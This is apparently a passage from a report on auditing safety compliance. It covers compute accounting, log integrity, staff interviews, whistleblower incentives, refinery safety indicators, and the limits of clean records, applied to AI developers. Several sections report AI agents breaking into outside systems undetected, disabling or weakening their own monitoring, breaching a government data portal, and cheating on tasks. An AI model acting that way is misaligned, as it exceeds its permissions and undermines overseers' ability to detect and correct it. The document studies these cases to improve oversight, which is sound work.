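When comparing records to check monitoring coverage, the reviewer should count all requests to the models, not only those labelled as coming from agents. Otherwise a relabelling flaw like the one METR found at Anthropic would remove the same requests from both sides of the comparison, and coverage would still look complete. The wrong label, like the cotton in Xi'an, corrupts the data before the system records it.

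Tickets have a different gap, because staff can only write one for a problem they have noticed. Anthropic has disclosed that its models broke into three organisations' systems during testing, and Charnock and colleagues note that these incidents initially went undetected. A reviewer who compared reports with tickets at that time would have found that they agreed, because neither recorded the incidents. Complaints or security logs from other organisations would be a better check.

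Payroll records can confirm that a company employs 40 people, but not that they work on safety. Job titles are easy to change, so the reviewer should also check which projects those people worked on during the past few months.

### An invented case of compute accounting

Compute accounting tracks how a developer uses its computing hardware, so that undeclared training or use would show. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model before its staff use it, and says it trained two models, A and B, between April and June. The reviewer first checks the chip seller's delivery records against a count at the data centre, and finds 40,000 chips in both. Over 91 days, those chips could supply 40,000 × 24 × 91, or about 87.4 million chip-hours. She then lists the developer's declared uses.

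| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training model A | 30 |
| Training model B | 12 |
| Serving customers | 24 |
| Small experiments | 9 |
| Idle or under repair | 6 |
| Unexplained | 6.4 |

The developer suggests that the unexplained chips were idle too. The reviewer asks the electricity company for its meter readings. If a chip and its cooling use 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.3 when idle, the site should have used about 79 gigawatt-hours if the unexplained chips were idle, and about 83 if they were working. The meter shows 83. The comparison is useful only if her estimate of power per chip is accurate, because a 5% error would be about as large as the difference between the two totals.

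She next reads the log of the scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. About 4.9 million of the missing hours went to training runs for model A that crashed and had to start again. Engineers' repair tickets from the same days match, so she accepts that explanation. Nearly all the rest went to a job labelled "data cleaning", which ran on 3,000 chips for 20 days from 20 May and used 1.44 million chip-hours. It regularly saved a file the size of a large model's weights, which data cleaning doesn't require.

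Access records show that 60 engineers began using the resulting model on 9 June, but the test system has no record of safety tests on it until 30 June. The team leader explains that the job gave model B extra training in computer security, and that everyone still thought of the result as model B. That explanation may be sincere, and the label may have been left over from an earlier job. But the model had new skills in a dangerous area, and staff used it for three weeks before anyone tested it. The reviewer can report that the list of models was incomplete. Whether the developer also broke its testing promise depends on how its framework defines a new model. If the framework has no definition, she should report that too.

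The undeclared training used only 1.6% of the chips' time. A job a tenth that size could go unnoticed among the small experiments, so compute accounting is much better at finding large training runs than small changes to an existing model. The developer could also have rented chips elsewhere. The reviewer should look for cloud companies in the developer's payment records and ask those companies directly what they supplied, since a bill forwarded by the developer is the kind of evidence EY accepted from Wirecard.

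Compute accounting is far less proven than bank confirmation. A bank balance has one correct value, but engineers have to choose labels for chip-hours and often do so carelessly. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the information that auditors should see. For now, auditors have good reason to ask more questions when they find an unexplained gap, but can take only modest reassurance from an account that balances.

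### Incomplete logs, altered logs and secrets

Reviewers who receive an extract cannot tell what it leaves out. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that they could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had to ask how the datasets they were analysing had been put together, and requested a fuller set of transcripts. A reviewer with direct access could compare the number of entries in two systems that should match, and check for missing hours around known incidents.

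If a developer sends a reviewer a hash of each day's log at midnight, the reviewer can later check whether the log she is shown has been altered. This takes almost no effort and reveals none of the log's contents, but it has to start before any trouble begins. It also cannot show that the entries were true when they were written, or that the system recorded everything that happened.

Operational records contain more secrets than a report, including customers' conversations, salaries and plans for future models. The reviewer doesn't need to take most of this away. For example, she can check staffing by counting the people on the payroll without copying their names or pay. In patent cases, as Charnock and colleagues describe, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers at its lawyers' offices, with every inspection logged and no copies removed. A developer could offer the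 same terms for its scheduler and traffic logs, provided the reviewer chooses which days' logs to read.

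## Interviewing staff and protecting those who report

In the invented compute case, the records showed that a job labelled "data cleaning" had produced a new model, but the reviewer had to ask the team leader why. Staff can also describe things that no system records, such as a check that everyone skips on busy nights. At Ali Enterprises, the employees' answers cast doubt on the training forms.

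Interviews are weak evidence on their own, so an inspector should use the answers to decide which records to pull and which tasks to watch.

### How to question staff

Suppose a food factory requires workers to switch off a mixing machine and padlock the switch before they clean the machine, so that nobody can start it while someone's arm is inside. The manual is clear and the training log is complete.

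The inspector should choose her interviewees from the full staff list, including night staff and agency workers, because a manager asked for names will suggest careful people. She sees each worker without a manager present and asks him to describe the last time he cleaned the machine. She doesn't mention the rule about locking the switch yet, since "Do you lock the switch?" invites a yes. Then she asks him to show her how he does it. He walks to the supervisor's office, waits for someone to open the cabinet, and returns with a padlock after nine minutes, for a cleaning job that takes four. That delay wouldn't appear in the manual, but it explains why workers might skip the lock.

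The inspector asks each of several workers what they do when production is behind, who can tell them to carry on without the lock, and what happened the last time somebody refused. If the manual gives the decision to the safety officer but the workers all name the shift supervisor, she has learned who can overrule the rule in practice. Conflicting answers may be innocent, because shifts develop their own habits. Identical wording is more suspicious, because people rarely describe their work in the same phrases.

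Finally, she checks the workers' answers against the factory's records. The production log shows 90 cleanings last month, but the padlock register shows only 11 sign-outs. Unless the factory keeps a second set of padlocks, the workers who admitted skipping the lock were telling the truth. Her report can cite the two records instead of the workers, which protects them and makes the finding harder to dispute.

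### How often insiders expose wrongdoing

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by a professional association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the cases. Internal audit came next with 15%, and external auditors found no more than 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources.

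These figures probably overstate how well tips would work against paper compliance. Nine in ten of the cases involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's assets, so the employer was the victim and usually had reason to welcome a tip. Managers who run a safety programme that exists only on paper may not want one. Tips can also come late. Frauds exposed by a tip had typically lasted 12 months, compared with six for those caught by surveillance or monitoring.

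Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds by large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each to work out who first brought it to light. Among the frauds that the company did not reveal itself, employees exposed 17%, ahead of the media and industry regulators (13% each), auditors (10%) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator (7%). The true employee share may be higher, because a fraud that an employee secretly reported to a journalist would count as a media discovery.

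Many more employees must have known and kept quiet, likely for fear of retaliation. Of the 17 employees in the study whose names became public after they spoke up, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Dyck and colleagues were surprised that anyone spoke up.

### Coached and frightened workers

*Hidden Harm* (2021), a report by the supply-chain non-profit Transparentem, describes how employers and recruiters prepared workers for audits at nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Workers told investigators that managers had coached them to lie about their ages or had hidden under-age colleagues. In Malaysia, recruiters told migrants to understate the fees they had paid for their jobs, sometimes deceiving the factory as well as the auditor. Several of the companies denied the findings.

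Some workers went along with this willingly because they feared that buyers would cancel their orders after a bad audit and that the factory would then cut jobs. Promising these workers secrecy does little, because the harm they fear comes from the finding itself. Transparentem did not ask every worker about audits, so its interviews don't measure how common coaching is. But it cites a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, in which 40% said they had met workers who seemed to have been coached.

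Factories can also hire consultancies for this preparation. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) reports that consultancies in many countries rehearse answers with workers and managers and help produce false documents. Coaching is more effective because of where the interviews take place. Human Rights Watch's *Social Audit Reforms and Labor Rights Ruse* (2020) reports that auditors usually talk to workers at the workplace, and Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion* adds that they sometimes do so in view of management.

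When the auditing firm ELEVATE surveyed workers in Bangladesh, 30% said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. Over the same period, its auditors there reported inhumane treatment, a broader category, at a rate of 0.18%. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since many workers can witness one incident, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. ELEVATE has acknowledged that such audits are not designed to capture harassment or forced labour.

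### Getting people to talk

Making interviews safer can help more than holding more of them. Suppose four workers know about a serious violation, and each has a 5% chance of mentioning it in a room next to the manager's office. Even if the inspector interviews the entire workforce, the chance that at least one of the four mentions it is only 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). If meeting away from the site raises each worker's chance to 25%, the chance that at least one mentions it rises to 68%. This calculation assumes that the four decide independently, which coaching would undermine.

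Transparentem's investigators meet workers away from the workplace, without the employer's knowledge, and speak to them in their own language. An auditing expert told Human Rights Watch that doing this properly means travelling to workers' homes and planning against retaliation, which takes longer than the few days clients pay for. An anonymous survey costs less and reaches more people, but the inspector can't ask a follow-up question or watch anyone demonstrate a task, so surveys are better for deciding where to send interviewers than for establishing what happened.

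Money also affects whether people report. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly but should not make workplaces more dangerous. Employees filed more safety complaints after the increases, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not baseless. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. An early version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that complaints would rise by 36.9% under a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs.

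Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, found that after North Carolina halved its unemployment benefits, harassment charges became more than 30% more "selective", meaning that people came forward only with stronger cases. An overseer who receives few complaints, nearly all of them justified, should therefore worry that staff are not reporting other problems.

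Legal protection looks weaker on its own. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds that employees uncovered fell from 18% to 13% afterwards. The numbers are too small to show that the law failed, but they give no sign that it worked. A law can stop a company from firing someone more easily than it can make colleagues friendly or the next employer willing to hire them. Staff may also not know they are protected. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' reporting programmes or doubt that anyone will investigate.

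The evidence for rewards is better. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries.

The usual objection to rewards is that they attract weak or invented claims. In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), protecting whistleblowers increased reports of misbehaviour, but unfounded claims made the participants playing prosecutors less inclined to investigate. Adding a cash reward to that protection could make this problem worse.

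Evidence from real lawsuits is more encouraging. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied three appeals-court decisions that made False Claims Act suits more rewarding in some parts of the United States but not others. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more suits, and the government spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits the government joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. If most of the new suits had been worthless, those shares should have fallen. Employees also did not become less likely to raise the matter inside the company first.

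The same study found milder consequences for whistleblowers than Dyck and colleagues had. Whistleblowers earned 7% to 9% less than similar colleagues, even ten years later, but their expected reward was about $140,000. They reported retaliation in about four-fifths of cases, and companies opened an internal investigation in only 6%. Both figures are probably worse than for complaints in general, because an employee whose company deals with the problem has less reason to sue. The Act also has provisions to discourage opportunistic suits, so a reward scheme without such provisions might do worse.

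### Questioning four AI developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Charnock and colleagues report that the companies also answered METR's detailed questionnaire on what the models could do, how staff used them and how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

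The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR calls an improvement on some of its earlier arrangements, but they decided which of their non-public facts could appear in it. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could also have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement.

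Asking four companies the same questions makes it easier to notice when one of them avoids an answer. But a questionnaire sent to a company is closer to a document request than to an interview, because the company can choose who answers and edit the reply. A reviewer would learn more by asking several engineers some of the questions separately. For example, she could ask each engineer to show her what they do when the monitoring system flags an agent, and to tell her who can instruct them to ignore the flag. She could then check the log of past alerts to see whether they usually do it that way.

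Charnock and colleagues suggest asking alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended, whether their current techniques will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. This is useful because logs don't contain the answer. If the researchers are much more pessimistic in private than their employer is in its published reports, the reviewer should find out why. The reviewer can also sit in on meetings, though Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

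### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the clause on shares and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

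The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the standard exit agreement, one of the few documents that can directly show why interviews are uninformative.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

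### What the law now protects

California's SB 53 partly addresses that argument. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or who report a violation of SB 53. Because breaking a published safety framework violates the law, a tester who reports that the company skipped a promised test can be protected even if the model turns out to be harmless. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

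The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices that logging has stopped would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the relevant authority, but not reports to journalists or outside reviewers. A reviewer's contract should therefore include the developer's promise not to punish staff for what they tell the reviewer.

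The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. The directive goes further than SB 53 in protecting some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. But, as Dey and colleagues point out, it does not require member states to offer rewards.

It is too early to judge either set of rules by its results. California's attorney general is due to start publishing yearly summaries of staff reports in January 2027, so there is no official count yet. Protecting staff also doesn't ensure that a company acts on their reports, as The New York Times' account of OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack suggests.

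### Small teams, shares and AI agents

Anonymity is harder to protect at an AI developer than in a factory with 2,000 workers. If only five people run a particular safety test, a finding about how they run it points to one of them. A reviewer can interview every team member for the same length of time, so that being interviewed doesn't identify anyone as the source. She can also publish only what she has confirmed from a record that many people can see.

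Survey methods that hide individual answers also work badly in small groups. In one of them, randomised response, each person privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Have you seen a required test skipped?" Those who get heads say yes regardless, and the others answer truthfully, so a yes incriminates nobody. If 26 of 40 people say yes, about 20 of them did so because they got heads. The other six are 30% of the roughly 20 people who answered truthfully, so an estimated 30% of staff have seen a test skipped. The margin of error on that estimate is about 30 percentage points either way, compared with about nine in a group of 400.

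Staff who own shares have a reason to stay quiet even without a restrictive exit agreement, since a scandal could lower the shares' value. Like the garment workers who feared cancelled orders, they may lose money if the reviewer finds a problem. SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward to offset that loss, and even a 30% share of its maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, which is unlikely to persuade an engineer with $2 million in shares. Developers could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing that staff who report a concern, or leave over one, can keep their shares and sell them on the same terms as everyone else.

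As developers delegate more work to AI agents, fewer people see how it is done. In the earlier example, four witnesses who each had a 25% chance of speaking gave the inspector a 68% chance of hearing about a violation. If agents do the work and one engineer supervises them, the inspector's chance falls to 25%, or to zero if nobody reads the agents' output.

Agents leave much fuller records than people do, but somebody has to read them. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to go through. They had to give much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, at a cost of roughly $400,000. They also could not question the model involved. Even then, they would have had to check its answers against the logs, because the answers might not have matched what it did during the attack.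 For safety work that agents carry out, a developer should name an employee who reads a sample of the output and can explain it, so that a reviewer has someone to interview.

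## Measuring outcomes

Staff can say whether a factory follows its safety rules, but may not know whether the rules prevent injuries. Outcome indicators, such as the number of injuries at a factory or the pollution from its chimney, seem the best test, because a company can't prevent injuries by writing a policy that nobody follows. Researchers counted injuries to see whether random inspections protect workers, and measured factories' emissions to test a reform of auditing in Gujarat.

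Those researchers could compare hundreds of sites, whereas an inspector usually has to judge one. Suppose a factory averages six injuries a year, and this year it reports three. Its safety may have improved, but if injuries occur at random around an average of six, the factory will have three or fewer in about 15% of years without changing anything. Orders may also have fallen, so that people spent fewer hours at the machines, or workers may have hidden injuries to protect a bonus. Some harm also appears too late to inform the inspector's judgment, such as illness from asbestos, which may not develop until decades after a worker breathes it in.

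The inspector can correct for some of this by dividing injuries by hours worked, comparing the factory with similar ones, and looking for unreported injuries in a clinic's files. Averaging over several years reduces the effect of luck but delays the answer. None of these corrections helps much with disasters, because a badly run site can go 30 years without one. She may therefore be tempted to judge the risk of a disaster from the number of common accidents.

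### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), traces the explosion to the restart of a unit that made ingredients for petrol. Operators pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without draining any. The tower's gauge worked only near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 48 metres deep, but the gauge showed 2.4 metres. A separate alarm for high levels failed to sound.

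The liquid overflowed and shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. It formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited at 1:20 p.m. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the drum below the stack.

Much of the safety paperwork was complete, but staff had ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure without doing them, and had marked an outdated version as current. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't check the computer records that showed it.

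Managers paid more attention to the injury rate, the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. In July 2004 they told a senior BP executive that the refinery's rate was its "best ever". BP's formula counted each of the three deaths at the refinery that year as one injury, the same as a broken wrist. Leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

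On 15 March 2005, the refinery's own safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that its safety performance that year "may be the best ever". BP's vice president for safety in refining said that senior executives had considered intervening at Texas City but did not because the injury rate had improved. OSHA, the regulator, made a similar mistake by concentrating on workplaces with high injury rates and giving less attention to the risk of rare disasters. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 "egregious willful" violations at the refinery and fined BP $21 million, its largest fine at the time.

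The injury rate and the number of leaks could move in opposite directions because they have different causes. Many ordinary injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which a company can reduce with training and reminders. Preventing explosions means replacing thin pipes, repairing gauges and hiring enough operators, which costs more. The operators on duty that day had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

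### What the Baker panel wanted BP to measure

At the CSB's urging, BP appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by the former secretary of state James Baker. The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries and concluded that injury rates should not be the only or main measure of "process safety", the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks. It gave BP six months to introduce both lagging indicators, which count past failures, and leading indicators, which are meant to show that protections are weakening before anything fails.

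The panel's temporary lagging indicator was an index of fires, explosions, hazardous releases, and the injuries and deaths they cause. Each fire, explosion, release or injury adds one point, and each death adds ten. Injuries from other causes, such as slipping on ice, don't count. In the panel's example, a plant with 400 employees has 10 fires, 9 hazardous releases, 3 injuries and 1 death in a year, which adds up to 10 + 9 + 3 + 10 = 32 points, or 8 per 100 employees. Under BP's old formula, the same events would have added only 1 to the injury rate.

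Small fires and leaks happen often enough to give a usable annual figure, and each is the kind of failure that can lead to an explosion. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, criticises the panel for sometimes confusing the distinction between personal and process safety with the one between lagging and leading indicators. The criticism is fair, because a count of leaks is a lagging indicator, yet it gave a clear warning at Texas City. BP's main mistake was to measure personal safety rather than process safety.

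Overdue maintenance is one of the simplest leading indicators, but the result can depend on what is counted. At BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, 442 piping systems were overdue for inspection in 2003, and 881 in 2004. The refinery also counted the overdue points at which it measured pipe thickness. That count fell from 68,164 to 60,030, so a manager could truthfully have reported either that the backlog had doubled or that it was shrinking.

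BP's figures for its Cherry Point refinery in Washington State show no overdue inspections in 2002, but in July of that year BP's own auditors had found 89 safety valves, 37 tanks and 81 vessels overdue for inspection. The refinery may have caught up by the end of the year, but the Baker panel doubted the figures. Auditors had also asked Cherry Point to test the firefighting water systems for two units. When they returned in 2005, they found that the refinery had closed the request with "intent of compliance—not actual compliance".

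A company can also count the hours that staff keep a safety alarm bypassed, perhaps because it kept sounding for no reason. A protection is missing during those hours, even if nothing goes wrong. An inspector should take this number from the control system's log, since staff may not write down each bypass.

Reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, are hard to interpret because a rise may mean that a site has become more dangerous or that its staff have become more willing to report problems. The stack at BP's Texas City refinery had released flammable material eight times before the 2005 explosion. Three of those releases were missing from every BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed staff's fear of the consequences of reporting as a major risk.

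Tying pay to an indicator can improve the work or only the paperwork. BP's Texas City refinery reported completing 95% of its process safety tasks on time in 2002, but only 79% in 2004, after BP had dropped that figure from its bonus formula. Staff may have done fewer tasks on time, or they may have stopped ticking off tasks they had never finished. Someone would have had to inspect the equipment to tell which.

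By January 2013, BP was reporting fires, leaks, overdue inspections and an incident index to its senior executives every quarter, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013). The CSB accepted this as carrying out one of its recommendations from the 2005 refinery disaster. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations by April 2025. These closures show that BP and others took the steps the CSB asked for, but measuring how much safer refineries became would require data on fires and leaks.

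### Judging rules and results separately

Companies can be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard, for having a system to manage their effects on the environment, but the standard doesn't set limits on pollution. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities performed better if they put the standard into practice well. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary of the study, the environmental results of certified firms that had invested little time or money in maintaining their systems did not differ significantly from those of uncertified firms.

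The certificate alone was a poor guide to a firm's environmental performance. But the study doesn't prove that putting the standard into practice reduces pollution, because well-managed firms may be better at both following the standard and controlling pollution. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that a neglected system has no effect.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, rates countries' rules and results separately. Its assessors check a country's laws and regulations against 40 recommendations, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. They also rate effectiveness on 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low, according to *FATF Mutual Evaluations* by the compliance software company MemberCheck. A country with an excellent law on seizing criminals' money could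 still score badly for effectiveness if its courts never used the law.

A 2022 FATF review put satisfactory technical compliance at 76% of countries but effectiveness at only 21%, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek. If both figures are shares of countries, at least 55% of countries had good rules but poor results. FATF has since started a new round of evaluations under a revised method, but by February 2026 it had adopted only five reports, too few to update the 2022 figures (FATF, 2026).

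Even FATF's effectiveness ratings depend partly on judgement. Assessors can't measure money laundering that goes undetected, and a country with few convictions may have either little laundering or weak policing. But FATF rates laws and results separately, so a country can't hide poor results behind good laws, as it could if FATF averaged the two.

### What a clean record can prove

Some disasters are so rare that even an honest and complete count reveals little. Suppose the chance of a disaster at a plant is *p* each year. As with an auditor's random sample, the chance that *n* independent years all pass without a disaster is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, we can ask what value of *p* would make such a record only 5% likely:

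(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, a clean record of *n* trials rules out only risks above about 3/*n*.

| Clean record | Highest risk it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 20 years at one plant | About 14% a year |
| 3,000 years of operation across many similar plants | 0.1% a year |
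| 300 test runs | 1% per run |
| 10,000 test runs | 0.03% per run |
| 3 million test runs | 1 in a million per run |

(The first figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is slightly too high for small *n*.)

These are upper limits, not estimates. A plant with 20 clean years may be very safe, but 20 years is too short to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10. Combining the records of many plants helps only if the plants are alike.

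For AI developers, the record is even shorter. If five companies had each built frontier models for four years without a catastrophe, their combined 20 company-years would again not rule out a risk of about 14% per company per year. The formula also assumes a constant risk. AI models become more capable every few months, so a clean record with last year's models is weak evidence about this year's.

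Test runs are much easier to collect. Suppose a developer runs an AI agent through 10,000 tests and it never tries to disable its monitoring. This is good evidence that the agent rarely does so under test conditions. But if the developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 attempts every day.

The tests may also be less independent than they look. If the 10,000 runs consist of 25 scenarios repeated 400 times each, and each scenario either always provokes the agent or never does, the developer has effectively run only 25 trials. Even after a clean result, about 11% of similar scenarios could still provoke the agent. The developer would therefore learn more from writing new scenarios than from repeating the old ones.

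### Incident counts and outside tests of AI

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The cases can help people learn how agents get out of control, but the total is nearly useless for estimating how often it happens without the number of tasks the agents performed and some idea of how thoroughly OpenAI searched. The cluster in May and June could mean that agents behaved worse then, that staff looked harder, or that OpenAI had yet to find or publish many later cases.

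Outside tests don't rely on what a company chooses to disclose. In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

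The gap between the best and worst models is too wide for one or two odd scenarios to explain. The gap between Astra and Fable is less reliable, because if every scenario had the same number of runs, a single scenario in which one model always cheated would add four percentage points to its score. Developers who learned what the tracker's scenarios were could also train their models to do well on them.

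Google's two very different scores show that the tracker measures models, not whether a company follows its safety framework. A reviewer who sees the 62.8% could ask what Google's own tests of Flash found and who approved its release. A low score should not reassure the reviewer about rarer dangers. Cheating, like slips and falls at a refinery, is common enough to measure, but a company that has reduced it may still be poorly protected against a catastrophe.

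A refinery's indicators of process safety have rough equivalents at an AI developer.

| At a refinery | At an AI developer | Why the number might look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue inspections | Safety tests and fixes past their deadline | Staff mark them as finished too early |
| Bypassed alarms | Hours when monitoring was off or weakened | The log covers only some systems |
| Near misses | Attempts by agents to exceed their permissions that a safeguard blocked | The detector has become worse |
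| Leaks | Agents acting outside their permitted systems, even harmlessly | Nobody outside complained |

An overseer could track these between disasters. On 20 October, for example, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A developer could report the total hours of weakened monitoring every month, whether or not any harm followed.

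### How long incidents go unnoticed or unreported

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). To learn from a delay like this, an overseer needs to know when the incident began, when the company detected it and when it told those affected. These dates show whether the company was slow to detect the incident, which calls for better monitoring, or slow to report it, which calls for a firmer deadline.

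Deadlines alone can reward a company for not looking for incidents. California's 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents starts when the developer discovers one, so a developer that discovers none can't miss the deadline. Average detection time has a similar flaw because it leaves out incidents the company hasn't detected yet. The three break-ins by Anthropic's models that initially went unnoticed would not have affected this average until somebody found them. Reviewers can measure detection more fairly by planting harmless fake incidents, because they know when each one began and can count those that staff never find.

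### Correcting for honest disclosure

A developer that searches carefully and publishes what it finds can look more dangerous than one that does neither. The following figures are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks performed by AI agents | 10 million | 5 million |
| Real incidents | 40 | 100 |
| Incidents the developer detects | 30 | 20 |
| Incidents it publishes | 30 | 10 |

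The public sees 30 incidents at A and 10 at B, so A appears to be three times worse. A reviewer reads the internal tickets and finds that B detected 20 incidents but published only half. She then plants 20 fake incidents at each company. A's staff find 15 (75%) and B's find 4 (20%). Dividing the detected incidents by these rates gives an estimate of 30 / 0.75 = 40 real incidents at A and 20 / 0.20 = 100 at B. That is 4 incidents per million tasks at A and 20 per million at B.

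The estimate is rough because only 20 incidents were planted. B's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, which would mean between about 45 and 350 real incidents. The estimate also assumes that the planted incidents are about as hard to find as the real ones. If planting incidents is impractical, the reviewer can collect incidents from outsiders' complaints and check how many the developer had already logged. This will probably overstate the developer's detection rate, since incidents that outsiders notice tend to be obvious.

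An overseer should also compare incidents of similar severity, because a developer that publishes every minor lapse will have a longer list than one that publishes only break-ins. Publishing the share of incidents that each developer found itself, before a victim or journalist did, would give companies some credit for searching. Penalties should be lower for incidents a developer reports than for those it hides, because otherwise its staff have the same reason to keep quiet as the workers at Texas City.

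## Keeping inspectors on site

Some regulators station an inspector at the site to work there every day, often for years, whereas a reviewer who plants fake incidents or copies a company's settings leaves when her visit ends.

Suppose a fault switches off part of a company's safety monitoring for ten days. A reviewer who visits for five days in every 90 has about a 16% chance of being there on at least one of those days. If she has a 10% chance of noticing the fault on each day she is there, her overall chance of finding it is about 5%. A resident inspector with the same daily chance would have a 65% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9^10), because she would be there for all ten days.

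A resident inspector also learns what is normal. If there are usually five unread alerts, a resident can tell that 40 means a bad week, but a visitor can't.

Resident inspectors also make compliance harder to stage. A factory can fool an announced visitor by complying for a few days, but with a resident on site it would have to comply all year. It could still cut corners at night or in places the resident rarely goes, so residents need to vary their hours and routes.

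### Nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses

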